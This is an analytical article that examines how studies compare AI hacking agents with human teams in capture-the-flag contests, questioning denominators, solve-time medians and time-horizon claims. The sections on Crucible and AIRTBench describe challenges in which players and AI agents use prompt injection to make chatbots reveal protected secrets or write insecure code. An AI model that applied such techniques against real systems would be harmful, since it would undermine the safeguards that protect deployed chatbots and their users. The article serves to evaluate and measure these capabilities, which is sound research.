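| | Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | 16% | 41% |
| | Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 16% | 42% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 20 of 62 | 859 | 11% | 22% |
| | Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | 31% | 62% |
| | Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 | 36% | 74% |
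| | Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | 39% | 80% |

Palisade's version of Claude Code solved as many challenges as CAI in AI vs. Humans. A week later, in Cyber Apocalypse, it finished in the lower half of the teams that solved anything. The tasks had changed far more than the agent between the two contests. Petrov and Volkov explain that their software couldn't work with remote machines, so the agent couldn't solve most of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges.

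The first contest was also too easy to separate the best entrants. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. No agent solved more than 19, so the highest place an agent could reach was 20th. CAI took that place because ties were broken by speed. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent and the entrant behind imperturbable had spent 17 hours, but both agents solved 19 challenges. They finished 13 places apart.

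Petrov and Volkov call the agents fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe CAI's entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. Like the humans, the agents were not a random sample. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools, and none of them took part, while CAI's makers volunteered without an invitation. The headline results also come from the best of seven agents in one contest and the best of four in the other. Reporting the best result is a fair way to look for the limits of AI, but a poor guide to how a typical agent performs.

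### Choosing the denominator

In AI vs. Humans, 245 of the 403 registered teams never submitted a correct flag. Some of them presumably never took part and should be left out of the comparison, but those that tried and failed should be counted. The figures don't show how many tried, so CAI's place among the teams that did lies somewhere between the top 5 per cent (if all 245 tried) and the top 13 per cent (if none did).

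The choice of comparison group matters even more for weak results. Palisade's React&Plan agent solved two of the 62 challenges in Cyber Apocalypse, which puts it in the top 40 per cent of registered teams but at the edge of the bottom fifth of teams that solved at least one. More than half of the registered teams scored nothing, so one correct flag was enough to beat the median registered team.

Petrov and Volkov give both percentages in the body of their paper but only the more flattering ones in the abstract, where they describe CAI's 859th place as "top-10%". Strictly, the top tenth of 8,129 teams ends at 812th place. They also conclude that the best AI outperformed 90 per cent of humans, but the ranking compares teams, which had an average of 2.3 registered players.

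Later accounts of the result give different team counts. Hack The Box describes the field as 403 human teams, although the registration total included the AI entrants, and Kearns and colleagues repeat the phrase. Anthropic puts the field at 161 teams. Hack The Box also counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves, while Petrov and Volkov's table lists seven agents, four of them with 19, so it probably leaves one out. These small differences barely matter, since 20th place is in the top 12 or 13 per cent of either 158 or 161 teams, but using 403 instead of 158 cuts the figure to 5 per cent.

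In *Cybersecurity AI*, a later paper on five contests, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) seem to use two different team totals for AI vs. Humans. Their table lists 163 teams and gives CAI's best position during play as sixth, ahead of 96.3 per cent of them. But they also write that CAI's best position in each of the five contests was ahead of at least 97.8 per cent of teams. That can only be true if the AI vs. Humans field was larger than 163, as it would be if it included all 403 registered teams.

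### Three hours of a five-day contest

CAI's developers ran it for only three hours in each of the March contests, and its rank fell as other teams kept playing. In AI vs. Humans it fell from sixth to 20th. In Cyber Apocalypse it was 22nd after three hours, with 30 of the contest's 77 flags (some challenges had more than one), and it finished 859th with the same score.

Neither rank compares CAI with human teams after equal working time. At the three-hour mark, some teams had probably not started, because the contest ran for days and players in dozens of countries had jobs and needed sleep. The final rank compares an agent that ran for three hours with teams that could have worked for most of a week. A fairer method would compare CAI's score with each team's score after that team's first three hours of play. Hack The Box could probably estimate this roughly, because it records when a player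 first opens a task.

CAI's later results make it doubtful that it would have stayed near 22nd place if its developers had left it running. In a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems run by the security company Dragos, CAI led more than 1,200 teams after seven to eight hours. It scored its last points at 20.3 hours, and its developers stopped it at hour 24, by which time it had used up the challenges it could solve with confidence. It finished sixth. Claude slowed down similarly at the Airbnb contest.

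A quick start also makes comparisons of speed misleading. CAI joined the University of Wisconsin-Stevens Point's Pointer Overflow contest on day 51 of 64 and solved 44 challenges in eight and a half hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues calculate that it solved challenges 17 times as fast as the leading teams did on their last day. But those teams had only the last few challenges left, while CAI still had all the easy ones, so the leaders' first day would have been a better comparison. The researchers also project that CAI would have reached the maximum score in about 80 hours, which assumes that it would have solved the remaining 27 per cent of challenges at the same rate.

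### What the median solve time leaves out

To compare agents with humans by more than rank, Petrov and Volkov estimated how long each challenge takes a person. They used Hack The Box's own measure of difficulty, the median time from opening a challenge to submitting its flag.

The median is a clear improvement on the first-solve times in Cybench and the CAI tests because it describes a typical solver instead of the fastest. One odd time like SpookyPass's would also have little effect on it.

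The measure leaves out everyone who never finished. Suppose 200 teams open a challenge, 50 solve it in a median time of one hour, and the other 150 give up after two hours. The recorded difficulty is one hour, but a typical team would need more than two, if it could solve the challenge at all. More people drop out of harder challenges, so the measure probably understates the difficulty of those challenges the most.

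Breaks push the figure in the other direction. A player who opens a challenge at 11 in the evening, looks at it for 20 minutes, goes to bed and solves it in 40 minutes the next morning may have a recorded time of nine hours. Parallel work can distort it either way. A team that downloads every file at the start sets all the clocks running at once, so its later solves look slow. Several teammates who share one puzzle make it look quick, and Hack The Box notes that many of the top teams in AI vs. Humans had five members. (A team of two came second, so numbers weren't everything.)

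Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out. The median time is still useful for ranking challenges, but an hour on this scale could mean 30 minutes of one person's work or several hours of a team's.

### A one-hour horizon, but whose hour?

Petrov and Volkov combined these times with the agents' results in Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, using the same kind of curve that Peters fitted to Cybench. They found that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. In the abstract they say AI agents can "reliably" solve such challenges, which is too strong, because the horizon is the challenge length at which an agent fails half the time.

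The text refers to a median CTF participant, but the caption of the graph it cites refers to "top 1% human teams". The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes the graph as plotting the AI's chance of success against the median human solution time, with the curve reaching 50 per cent at 1.3 hours (78 minutes). The two descriptions are consistent if the times are medians within the top 1 per cent of teams, which would be about 81 of the registered teams or 40 of those that solved at least one challenge.

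If so, the wording in the text understates the agents' ability. A task that takes a team in the top 1 per cent 78 minutes would probably take an ordinary participant much longer. Anyone who wants to quote the one-hour figure for a particular group should recalculate it from the public event data that the paper links to.

The true horizon of the best agents in March 2025 may have been longer than an hour. CAI stopped after three hours, and the other three agents couldn't use remote machines. The curve counts a challenge as a failure if no agent solved it, or perhaps if one particular agent didn't (the paper doesn't specify). Either way, some of the failures were challenges that CAI never had time to try, and Petrov and Volkov don't mention adjusting for this.

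Peters attributed the six-minute horizon for hacking partly to the use of first-solve times. The rough one-hour figure uses the median times of many teams instead of the fastest team's time, and it removes the tenfold gap between hacking and METR's software tasks. This supports Peters's explanation but doesn't prove it, because Palisade's contest used different challenges, and CAI's developers had built their agent to win, whereas Peters tested models under tight limits.

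### Beginners and professionals in one field

Both contests were open to anyone, so the human times mix first-time players with professionals. Some of the fastest people in AI vs. Humans were very experienced. When Palisade asked how they had kept up with the agents, one said he had played for years on internationally ranked teams. A median across all entrants depends on how many beginners entered, which is unrelated to the AI's ability.

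Petrov and Volkov anticipate this. They treat a team's leaderboard rank as a sign of its expertise and recalculate the horizon with larger and smaller shares of the top teams counted as experts. They report that the estimates keep "a similar order of magnitude".

That is enough to rule out a horizon of one minute or one week, but it is less reliable for finer comparisons. Horizons of 20 minutes and three hours could both pass as the same order of magnitude as one hour, yet they differ by a factor of nine. At Peters's estimated doubling time of five months, that is about 16 months of progress. A company could make its agent look a year ahead of a rival's just by choosing different experts.

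The stability may also come partly from recording times only for teams that solve a challenge. If only 50 teams solve a hard challenge, 35 of them from the top 1 per cent, widening the group to the whole field adds thousands of teams but only 15 solve times, so the median will hardly move. A wider group adds many slow solvers only on easy challenges. The horizon therefore never fully represents beginners, whatever share of teams the researchers choose.

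Using the leaderboard this way is also somewhat circular, because teams reach the top by solving these same challenges. Having more members and more free time also helps them get there. An independent measure of skill, such as a team's record in earlier contests, would be better. But the basic objection applies to any open contest, and Petrov and Volkov deserve credit for testing how much it matters, whereas many papers quote a single number.

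### Claude's places in seven contests

Anthropic entered Claude in AI vs. Humans and six other contests in 2025. Claude was almost certainly the team FCT, since a frontier AI laboratory ran FCT, and the team's score and rank match those Anthropic gives.

| Contest | Claude's place | Share of teams |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate cyber defence, western US qualifier | 10th of 28 | top 36% |
| PicoCTF | 297th of 10,460 | top 3% |
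| AI vs. Humans | 30th of 161 | top 19% |
| Collegiate cyber defence, western US regional | 6th of 9 | top 67% |
| PlaidCTF | no solves | none |
| DEF CON qualifier | no solves | none |
| Airbnb | 39th of about 180 | top 22% |

Anthropic says Claude often placed in the top 25 per cent, which it did in three of the seven competitions. The percentages use different denominators. PicoCTF's is based on all registered teams, while AI vs. Humans' is based on roughly the number of teams that solved at least one challenge. Using all 403 registered teams in AI vs. Humans would put Claude in the top 8 per cent.

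Another weakness of ranking only the teams that scored is that it leaves out an agent's worst results, such as the two zeros. About 70 per cent of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude tied with most of the field there, but it has no rank among the teams with at least one solve.

The defence contests are hard to compare with the rest because teams protect a network while the organisers attack it. In the qualifier, the attackers were less aggressive towards Claude than towards the students. In the regional final, only the human teams had to defend physical equipment such as security cameras.

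Claude started the two-day AI vs. Humans contest 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculates that an on-time start would have lifted it from 30th to 22nd and made it the best AI entrant. The eight-place gain is believable, given how many teams were tied on 19 solves, but the claim that Claude would have been the best AI entrant is hard to reconcile with Petrov and Volkov's table, which lists other agents at 20th and 21st.

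### Results from 2026

Newer models have done better. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared 12 autonomous agents (four software frameworks, each with three models) with the human scoreboard of a live contest. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points, enough for second place. It ran for about four hours in total and cost $95.32 in model fees. The same framework scored only 1,100 points with the older Haiku 3.5.

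AI agents made slower progress in the hardest contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (April 2026) judged that AI working alone still couldn't solve most of the challenges at events such as DEF CON's, where Claude had scored nothing a year earlier. It adds that at easier events, so many teams finish every challenge that speed decides the winner, which favours teams that can pay for more agents.

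Human teams that compete without AI agents are also becoming rare. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest for businesses had their own AI agents. An agent that placed 20th in that contest would have lost mostly to people working with other agents.

The closest recent counterpart to Palisade's experiment is the July 2026 final of Codegate, a South Korean contest. The university KAIST and the contest's organisers built an AI hacker and entered it as a guest. *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports that it came 18th of 21 entrants in the general division. That is near the bottom in percentage terms, but 3,333 people from 88 countries had entered the online qualifier and only 20 human teams reached the final. Coming 18th may well represent more skill than coming 859th of 8,129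 in Cyber Apocalypse, although the AI didn't have to qualify.

The agent worked without human help, and its rank changed as much as CAI's had. It was 18th an hour into the 24-hour final and seventh three hours later, according to *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026), a report from the hall. An organiser said then that it had briefly been higher, but it finished 18th.

The contest's rules help to explain the swing, because a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. An agent that collects the easier flags early can therefore lose points as others catch up. The organisers said many human teams were also holding back finished answers to check them, which made those teams look slower than they were. Blue Water, the winner in both previous years, was 17th half an hour after the start.

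김 doesn't name the model behind KAIST's agent, so the agent's rank is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that by December OpenAI's model had solved AISI's hardest range in all 12 of its runs.

KAIST's agent also came second in Codegate's junior division, which is for people under 19. The juniors played alone for 12 hours, while the adults played in teams for 24.

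## Solve rates and average times from Crucible's self-selected players

KAIST's agent and its opponents at least faced the same challenges over the same hours. Players on Crucible, a free platform from the security company Dreadnode, choose which challenges to try, leave when they like and can come back months later. The challenges involve attacking AI systems. Dreadnode's *Welcome to Crucible* describes tasks such as altering an image so that a model misreads it, and prompt injection, which means wording a request so that a chatbot breaks its instructions.

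*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 70 of these challenges. The models worked without human help, from the same description and starter code that human players get. They wrote Python to interact with the target and had up to 100 steps per run. Each model made ten runs at each challenge, except GPT-4.5, which averaged about five because OpenAI retired it during the study. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeding in 46.9 per cent of its runs.

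The team, which works at Dreadnode, then compared the agents with Crucible's human players. They conclude that agents finish in minutes what takes people hours or days, with comparable success rates, and that agents are more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges.

### What the human columns count

The human figures cover only 27 of the 70 challenges. For each of these, the table gives the number of users and solves, the solve rate among those users, and the average time in hours. The paper doesn't define "user" or specify when timing starts.

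An earlier study from the same company, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed Crucible's logs for 30 challenges that involve language models. The logs hold 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days, so a user is anyone who submitted at least one attempt. The study measures solve time from a player's first submission to the successful one, "regardless of any breaks or pauses".

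The AIRTBench table probably uses the same definitions. The two studies share authors and a platform, and their averages for the popcorn challenge are 77.3 and 77.2 hours, though other rows differ a great deal.

| Challenge | Study | Users | Solves | Solve rate | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | Dawson and colleagues | 180 | 148 | 82% | 41.6 |
| | Mulla and colleagues | 492 | 420 | 85% | 68.1 |
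| whatistheflag4 | Dawson and colleagues | 73 | 41 | 56% | 11.5 |
| | Mulla and colleagues | 200 | 97 | 48% | 288.3 |
| turtle | Dawson and colleagues | 69 | 4 | 6% | 1,296.5 |
| | Mulla and colleagues | 87 | 10 | 11% | 1,015.2 |

The earlier paper has more users in all three cases. AIRTBench doesn't explain the difference, but it may draw on an older copy of the logs or leave some players out. The solve rates are fairly stable apart from turtle's, which nearly doubles. The average times are less stable, and the figure for whatistheflag4 is 25 times as long in one study as in the other.

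Many of Crucible's users probably came through events, such as a Singapore government contest in October 2024 that drew over 1,600 participants, according to NUS's *Singapore AI CTF*. Singapore has more users in the logs than any other country. Half of all users tried no more than two challenges, and 41.1 per cent never solved one. One person submitted 37,698 attempts, almost 18 per cent of the total, but counts the same in a solve rate as someone who sent one message and left.

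People who signed up but never submitted anything don't appear in these statistics, and that group can be large. b3rt0ll0 and z4nn (2025) report in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* that only 217 of 504 registrants took part in a ten-day contest on the same subject.

### Six parts, fewer and fewer players

The whatistheflag series shows the effect of letting players leave. In each of its six parts, the player has to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret string that its instructions tell it to protect. Later parts add defences, such as a list of blocked words. The last column of this table divides each part's solves by the 187 people who tried part 1.

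| Part | Users | Solves | Share of that part's users | Share of the original 187 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 132 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 121 | 81 | 67% | 43% |
| 3 | 94 | 41 | 44% | 22% |
| 4 | 73 | 41 | 56% | 22% |
| 5 | 59 | 28 | 47% | 15% |
| 6 | 51 | 25 | 49% | 13% |

Almost three quarters of the players had left by part 6. The published solve rate doesn't reflect this, so on its own it makes part 6 look only somewhat harder than part 1.

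The 49 per cent figure estimates how often people who choose to attempt part 6 solve it. Those people are probably better than average, or at least more persistent. The 13 per cent figure estimates what share of the people who try part 1 go on to solve part 6, which is useful to someone running a course. It understates ability because it counts everyone who left as a failure, including those who got bored or ran out of time.

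If the 136 missing players would all have failed part 6, the success rate for the original 187 would be 13 per cent. If they would have done as well as those who stayed, it would be 49 per cent, and if half as well, about 31 per cent. We can't determine from the logs which figure is closest. The 187 also chose to play, so even the correct figure wouldn't be the success rate of a typical security professional or a typical Crucible member.

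Dividing by 187 also assumes that everyone began with part 1, which may not be true. Players didn't have to solve one part before trying the next. Only 41 people solved part 3, but 73 tried part 4, so at least 32 people tried part 4 without having solved part 3.

The solve rate rises from 44 to 56 per cent between parts 3 and 4, either because part 4 is easier or because the weaker players had left. The human figures don't show which, and in the larger data set the rate falls slightly, from 51 to 48 per cent. The agents' results are more helpful here because agents can't drop out, and every model made the same or nearly the same number of attempts at both parts. Seven of the 12 models succeeded more often on part 4 and only one succeeded less often, so part 4 is probably easier, at least for models.

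### How a typical solve of minutes becomes an average of days

Most people who tried bear4, a chatbot puzzle labelled Easy, solved it, but the 148 solvers took an average of 41.6 hours, about a full working week. The agents that solved it typically took between 24 and 84 seconds. It is unlikely that every volunteer worked on the puzzle for a week, and long breaks by a few of them could produce the same average. If 140 finished in 20 minutes and the other eight gave up, then came back 32 days later and solved it, the average would be 42 hours.

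Judging from the logs, something like this happened across the platform. Mulla and colleagues report that successful users spent a median of 22 minutes, but don't say whether that includes breaks. Elsewhere they give medians of 1.5 minutes for solves by hand and 11.6 minutes for automated ones, which can't be reconciled with the 22 minutes unless they measure something different. All three medians are far below 11.3 hours, the lowest average for any of their 30 challenges.

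One solver tripled the average time on a challenge called librarian, much as SpookyPass inflated CAI's total on Hack The Box. The 33 people who solved librarian took an average of 241.5 hours. The published breakdown implies that 32 of them worked by hand and averaged 81 hours, while the other used automation and took 5,377 hours, or 224 days. Some of the "human" times in these tables therefore belong to people running scripts.

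The effect on a speed comparison is clearest on whatistheflag4. Claude took 5.2 minutes in its successful runs. Mulla and colleagues report that people working by hand took 3.9 minutes, apparently a median.

| Human time on whatistheflag4 | How many times faster Claude was |
|---|---|
| 288.3 hours, average in the earlier study | 3,327 |
| 11.5 hours, average in AIRTBench | 133 |
| 3.9 minutes, apparently the median by hand | 0.75 |

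By the last measure, Claude was slower than the typical successful person, as were four of the other seven models that solved the challenge. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because the human clock starts at the first submission, which leaves out the time spent reading the task. But a few minutes of reading is too little to explain the difference between 0.75 and 133.

### Four people and a turtle

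The claim of a 5,000-fold advantage on hard challenges probably rests on turtle, the only challenge labelled Hard in the human table. The player has to get a code-writing model to produce a program with a security flaw. Claude solved it in 8.9 minutes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18.4 and Meta's Llama 4 in 0.3. The human average of 1,296.5 hours is about 8,700, 4,200 and 259,000 times as long, respectively. Dawson and colleagues don't show which calculation they used.

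The human average of 1,296.5 hours, or about 54 days, comes from four people. Two who took an hour each and two who came back after 108 days would produce exactly that average. Only one person solved turtle when it was first released, in the Singapore contest. GovTech's *Singapore AI CTF (26 Oct 2024)* (2024) describes that event as a 48-hour online round and a four-hour final. The average must therefore come mostly from people who solved turtle on the platform afterwards, and nobody knows how much of that time they spent working on it.

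The agents' times have a different flaw because they cover only successful runs. Each of the three models solved turtle once in ten runs. Claude's successful run took 30 steps. If its nine failures each used all 100 steps at the same pace, Claude would have needed about 4.6 hours of running time for one flag, and its advantage over the human average would fall from a factor of 8,700 to about 280. Its ten runs cost about $49 in model fees, and Gemini's cost about $154. Across all models and challenges, failed runs averaged 186 messages and successful ones averaged 19.

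Leaving out failures makes the human results look better too, because the 1,296.5 hours exclude the time spent by the 65 people who tried turtle and never solved it. No one recorded how long those people kept trying, so we can't calculate how far the two omissions offset each other.

Dawson (2025) points out in *Do LLM Agents Have AI Red Team Capabilities?*, a post on the company's blog, that no model solved turtle more than once. But he also repeats the 5,000-fold figure without saying that the human times include breaks or that the longest times come from so few people.

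The agents may still have been much faster than people on many of the easier challenges. They took 24 to 84 seconds on bear4, which would be 16 to 55 times faster than a person who needed 22 minutes. This comparison is rough because the 22-minute figure is for the whole platform. A median for each challenge, counting only time in active sessions, would show whether the agents were faster. Dreadnode could probably calculate these medians because its logs record when each attempt was made.

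### Success by label

Across all 70 challenges and 12 models, the agents succeeded in 31.7 per cent of runs on Easy challenges, 10.7 per cent on Medium ones and 1.8 per cent on Hard ones. These averages depend on which models took part. Qwen 32B, for example, made formatting errors in 697 of its 700 runs, so its near-total failure is weak evidence of how hard the challenges were.

Claude alone makes for a clearer comparison with people. The next table averages the results for the 27 challenges that have human figures.

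| Label | Challenges | Human solve rate | Claude's successful runs | Solved by Claude at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 | 55% | 57% | 15 |
| Medium | 7 | 21% | 26% | 3 |
| Hard | 1 | 6% | 10% | 1 |

The human and Claude percentages are very close, which gives some support to the claim of comparable success rates. But they measure slightly different things, because a person counts as a solver after any number of attempts over any number of weeks, while each of Claude's runs ended after 100 steps. Counting the challenges Claude solved at least once in ten runs may give a better comparison with a persistent human, and by that measure Claude did better than most players.

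The labels were bound to follow the human results to some extent because, according to Mulla and colleagues, Dreadnode assigned difficulty partly from observed success rates. Hack The Box's 2021 criteria for machines didn't include success rates. Some labels also changed between studies. The whatistheflag series was Medium in the earlier study and is Easy in AIRTBench, while librarian and the two brig challenges went from Hard to Medium. The lower label is hard to justify for the brig challenges, because their human solve rates are 6 and 5 per cent, no better than turtle's.

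An agent can solve some challenges in a difficulty tier and still fail most of the others. Claude succeeded in 14 of its 100 runs on the ten Hard challenges, but nine of those successes were on one challenge, Pickle, and it failed every run on seven of the ten.

### Where people and agents disagree

Extractor, its sequel and probe all ask the player to extract information that a chatbot has been instructed to protect. Extractor is labelled Easy, and 212 people solved it, 28 per cent of those who tried, but only one model run did, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sequel was solved by 99 people and no model. On probe, 31 per cent of users succeeded, and one run by DeepSeek R1 also succeeded. The agents were good at other kinds of prompt injection, so their poor results here look like a specific weakness of the models or of the software around them.

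Conversely, Claude succeeded in half its runs on miner, a Medium challenge that only 13 per cent of users solved. The other 11 models never solved it.

Some disagreements may come from changes to the platform. Canadian Eh was solved by 38 per cent of users, while OpenAI's o3-mini solved it every time. In April, Dreadnode (2025) fixed a bug in the flag-submission function in that challenge's starter code, so a few people may have found the answer before the fix and been unable to submit it.

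On 25 March 2025 the company also replaced the model that players attack in nine of the 27 challenges, including popcorn, librarian and both brigs. The earlier study's logs end four days before the change. At least some of the agents were tested after it, since the tested version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from May. No agent solved any of those four challenges, although people had solved all of them. The new target can't fully explain these failures, because agents did well on some of the other five challenges. In the earlier study, about 22 of popcorn's 26 users ran scripts, and nobody working only by hand solved it.

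### No newer scores on the same challenges

The models in AIRTBench date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Dawson promised regular updates, but as of mid-2026 Dreadnode had not changed the public data set since 17 June 2025, and the project's code page listed no later results. Scores from a new run might not be comparable with Crucible's older human solve rates. In May 2025 the company made some challenges harder "to align with model improvements", so those rates may describe easier versions.

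Results on other tests suggest that current models would do far better. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites an AISI evaluation from February 2026 in which the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges. This is only indirect evidence, because the challenges came from general hacking contests for school and university students and did not involve attacking AI systems. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that testing companies were already designing replacement tests in summer 2026.

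In 2026, Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* still summarised recent research as showing that agents solve most such challenges, and do so much more efficiently than people. But in AIRTBench, only two of the 12 models solved more than half of the challenges.

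## Whether human difficulty predicts AI difficulty in NeuroGrid and a 2026 contest study

The Crucible results suggested that people and agents find different tasks hard, but the two groups worked under different limits and sometimes attacked different targets. NeuroGrid, a contest that Hack The Box ran in November 2025, gave both groups the same 36 challenges over the same three days. If tasks that are harder for people are also harder for agents, an agent that solves Hard tasks should also solve most Easy ones. Otherwise, we can infer much less about an agent from difficulty labels designed for people.

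Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares 958 teams that entered as human-only with 120 that used AI agents. It includes only teams that attempted at least one challenge, out of 1,337 and 156 registered. The challenges covered nine subjects and four difficulty tiers, from Very Easy to Hard.

### People on both sides

People directed the AI agents on the 120 teams, giving them varying amounts of help. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how an agent called BoxPwnr came fifth among the AI-assisted teams. 0ca reports solving no challenges by hand, but restarted the agents, encouraged them to try something else when they gave up, and worked interactively with a model on five challenges. CAI, the Alias Robotics agent, won with 41 of the 45 flags (some challenges had several). Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call it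 autonomous, but its operators could also steer it.

Hack The Box doesn't say whether it checked that the human-only teams at NeuroGrid worked without AI. But in its rules for a 2026 event, it allowed AI as a co-pilot, banned autonomous solves, and reserved the right to review teams with suspicious timing. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a veteran player argues that contest scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. If some human-only teams at NeuroGrid secretly used AI, the published gap between the groups is probably too small.

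Help Net Security reasonably calls NeuroGrid a cleaner test than Hack The Box's 2026 contest, where many teams mixed people and agents. Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison", but the teams chose which side to enter. People who can set up an agent and supervise it for three days may be more skilled or more determined than the average entrant, so the results don't show how much a given team would gain from using AI.

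### Why one contest gives both "3.2 times" and "70 per cent higher"

Hack The Box reports that the AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of the human-only teams. It also reports that their solve rate was 70 per cent higher (27 per cent against 16), or 1.7 times the human-only rate. The two figures cover different teams and are averaged differently.

The 3.2 figure covers every team that attempted a challenge. The 70 per cent figure covers only teams that solved at least one, which were 87 of the 120 AI-assisted teams and 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Hack The Box calls these human-only teams "top" teams in its press release, although a single Very Easy solve was enough to qualify. Leaving out the teams with no solves removes more than half of the human-only teams but just over a quarter of the AI-assisted ones. The number of solvers on each challenge stays the same, so human-only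 solve rates rise much more than AI-assisted ones, and every AI-to-human ratio falls by just over a third.

Hack The Box gets 3.2 by dividing the AI-assisted solve rate by the human-only rate on each challenge, then averaging the 36 ratios. The other figure is the ratio of the average solve rates. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve two challenges at rates of 60 and 6 per cent, and human-only teams solve them at 30 and 1 per cent. The ratios for the two challenges are 2 and 6, which average 4, but the average solve rates are 33 and 15.5 per cent, a ratio of 2.1.

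The published rates and team counts are enough to estimate what each combination of choices would have given:

| Teams counted | Average of the 36 ratios | Ratio of average solve rates |
|---|---|---|
| All that attempted a challenge | 3.2 (published) | about 2.7 |
| Those that solved at least one | about 2.0 | 1.7 (published) |

Hack The Box averages the ratios so that challenges with many participants don't dominate the result, but challenges with very few human solvers can then dominate it instead. diemoeve, a solo player who finished in the human-only top four, reports in the write-up *Neurogrid CTF* that only three entrants solved the Medium challenge Shugo No Michi. If, for example, six AI-assisted teams solved it, the ratio would be 16. One more human solver would cut that to 12 and lower the average across all 36 challenges by about 0.1.

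### Does AI help most on Medium tasks?

The average ratio was 2.40 on Very Easy challenges, 3.89 on Medium ones and 2.97 on Hard ones. Hack The Box concludes that the AI advantage peaks at Medium difficulty and then shrinks.

In percentage points, though, AI-assisted teams had their largest advantage on the easiest tasks. They solved an average of 42.6 per cent of Very Easy challenges, against 19.1 per cent for human-only teams, a gap of 23.5 points. On Easy challenges the rates were 20.1 and 5.9 per cent, a gap of 14.2 points. The contest-wide averages imply rates of roughly 8 and 2 per cent for Medium and Hard challenges combined, a gap of about six points. Ratios tend to grow as the human rate approaches zero, so they can rise even as the gap shrinks. They also depend on how the rates are averaged, since 42.6 divided by 19.1 is 2.23, not 2.40.

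The drop in the AI advantage from Medium to Hard depends heavily on a few challenges. According to 0ca, no AI-assisted team solved Gemsmith (Medium), Mantra (Hard) or The Bank That Breathed Numbers (Hard). If Hack The Box counted these as ratios of zero, as its method implies, the ratio averaged about 3.9 on the remaining Hard challenges and about 4.3 on the remaining Medium ones, so the AI advantage was almost as large on Hard challenges as on Medium ones when the unsolved challenges are excluded.

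The ratios varied more by subject than by tier, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, where players repair vulnerable programs. Each subject had only about four challenges, so some of this variation could be due to chance. The variation still suggests that an agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as on how hard people find it.

### The strongest teams

The ratio falls from 3.2 across all active teams to 2.84 in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5 per cent. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the 1.69 figure compares about six AI-assisted teams with 48 human-only ones. The ratio also falls partly because solve rates cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the best human-only teams solved half the challenges, for example, AI-assisted teams could have at most twice their solve rate.

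The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges. The best AI-assisted team solved 32, missing the three that no agent solved and one other. This is good evidence that some people could still solve challenges that the agents of late 2025 could not. But the human winner came from a field eight times as large, which makes an exceptional result more likely.

By median solve time, AI-assisted teams in the top 5 per cent were about 4.1 times as fast as their human-only counterparts. Across all teams with a solve, AI-assisted teams were 1.4 times as fast. According to the press release, lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5 per cent slower, often because their agents got stuck in loops.

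Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these results because it sells both training for people and testing for AI agents, and so benefits from the conclusion that employers need both. SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025) covers the launch of the company's agent-testing service on 3 December, ten days after the contest. The NeuroGrid report, addressed to heads of security, also recommends budgeting for AI-assisted training. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to prefer the solve rates to the headline multiples.

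### One agent's path through the tiers

BoxPwnr's results show that difficulty labels can be poor predictors of what a particular agent will solve. 0ca first ran BoxPwnr on all 36 challenges with Grok 4.1 Fast, a free model, and later switched to stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex. This table covers the 35 challenges that 0ca names.

| Label | Challenges | Solved with Grok alone | Solved by the end |
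|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Easy | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Medium | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Hard | 8 | 1 | 4 |

With Grok, BoxPwnr solved a Hard challenge but failed seven of the nine Very Easy ones. The Hard challenge was in coding, and the agent also solved the coding challenges in the other three tiers, so for this model the subject mattered more than the difficulty label. Some of the early failures may have been technical, because 0ca had to adapt the software to the contest's new system for starting targets. By the end, after 0ca used better models and gave more help, the remaining failures were mostly in the Hard tier, as the labels would predict.

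When an agent's results contradict a difficulty label, the label may be wrong for people too. diemoeve lists the Easy challenge Odayaka Waters at 925 points and the Very Easy Sakura's Embrace at 975, while Shugo No Michi, which had three solves, was worth 1,000. If challenges lost points as more teams solved them, more teams solved the Easy challenge than the Very Easy one. BoxPwnr with Grok also solved Odayaka Waters but not Sakura's Embrace, so Sakura's Embrace may have been the harder of the two for both the agent and people.

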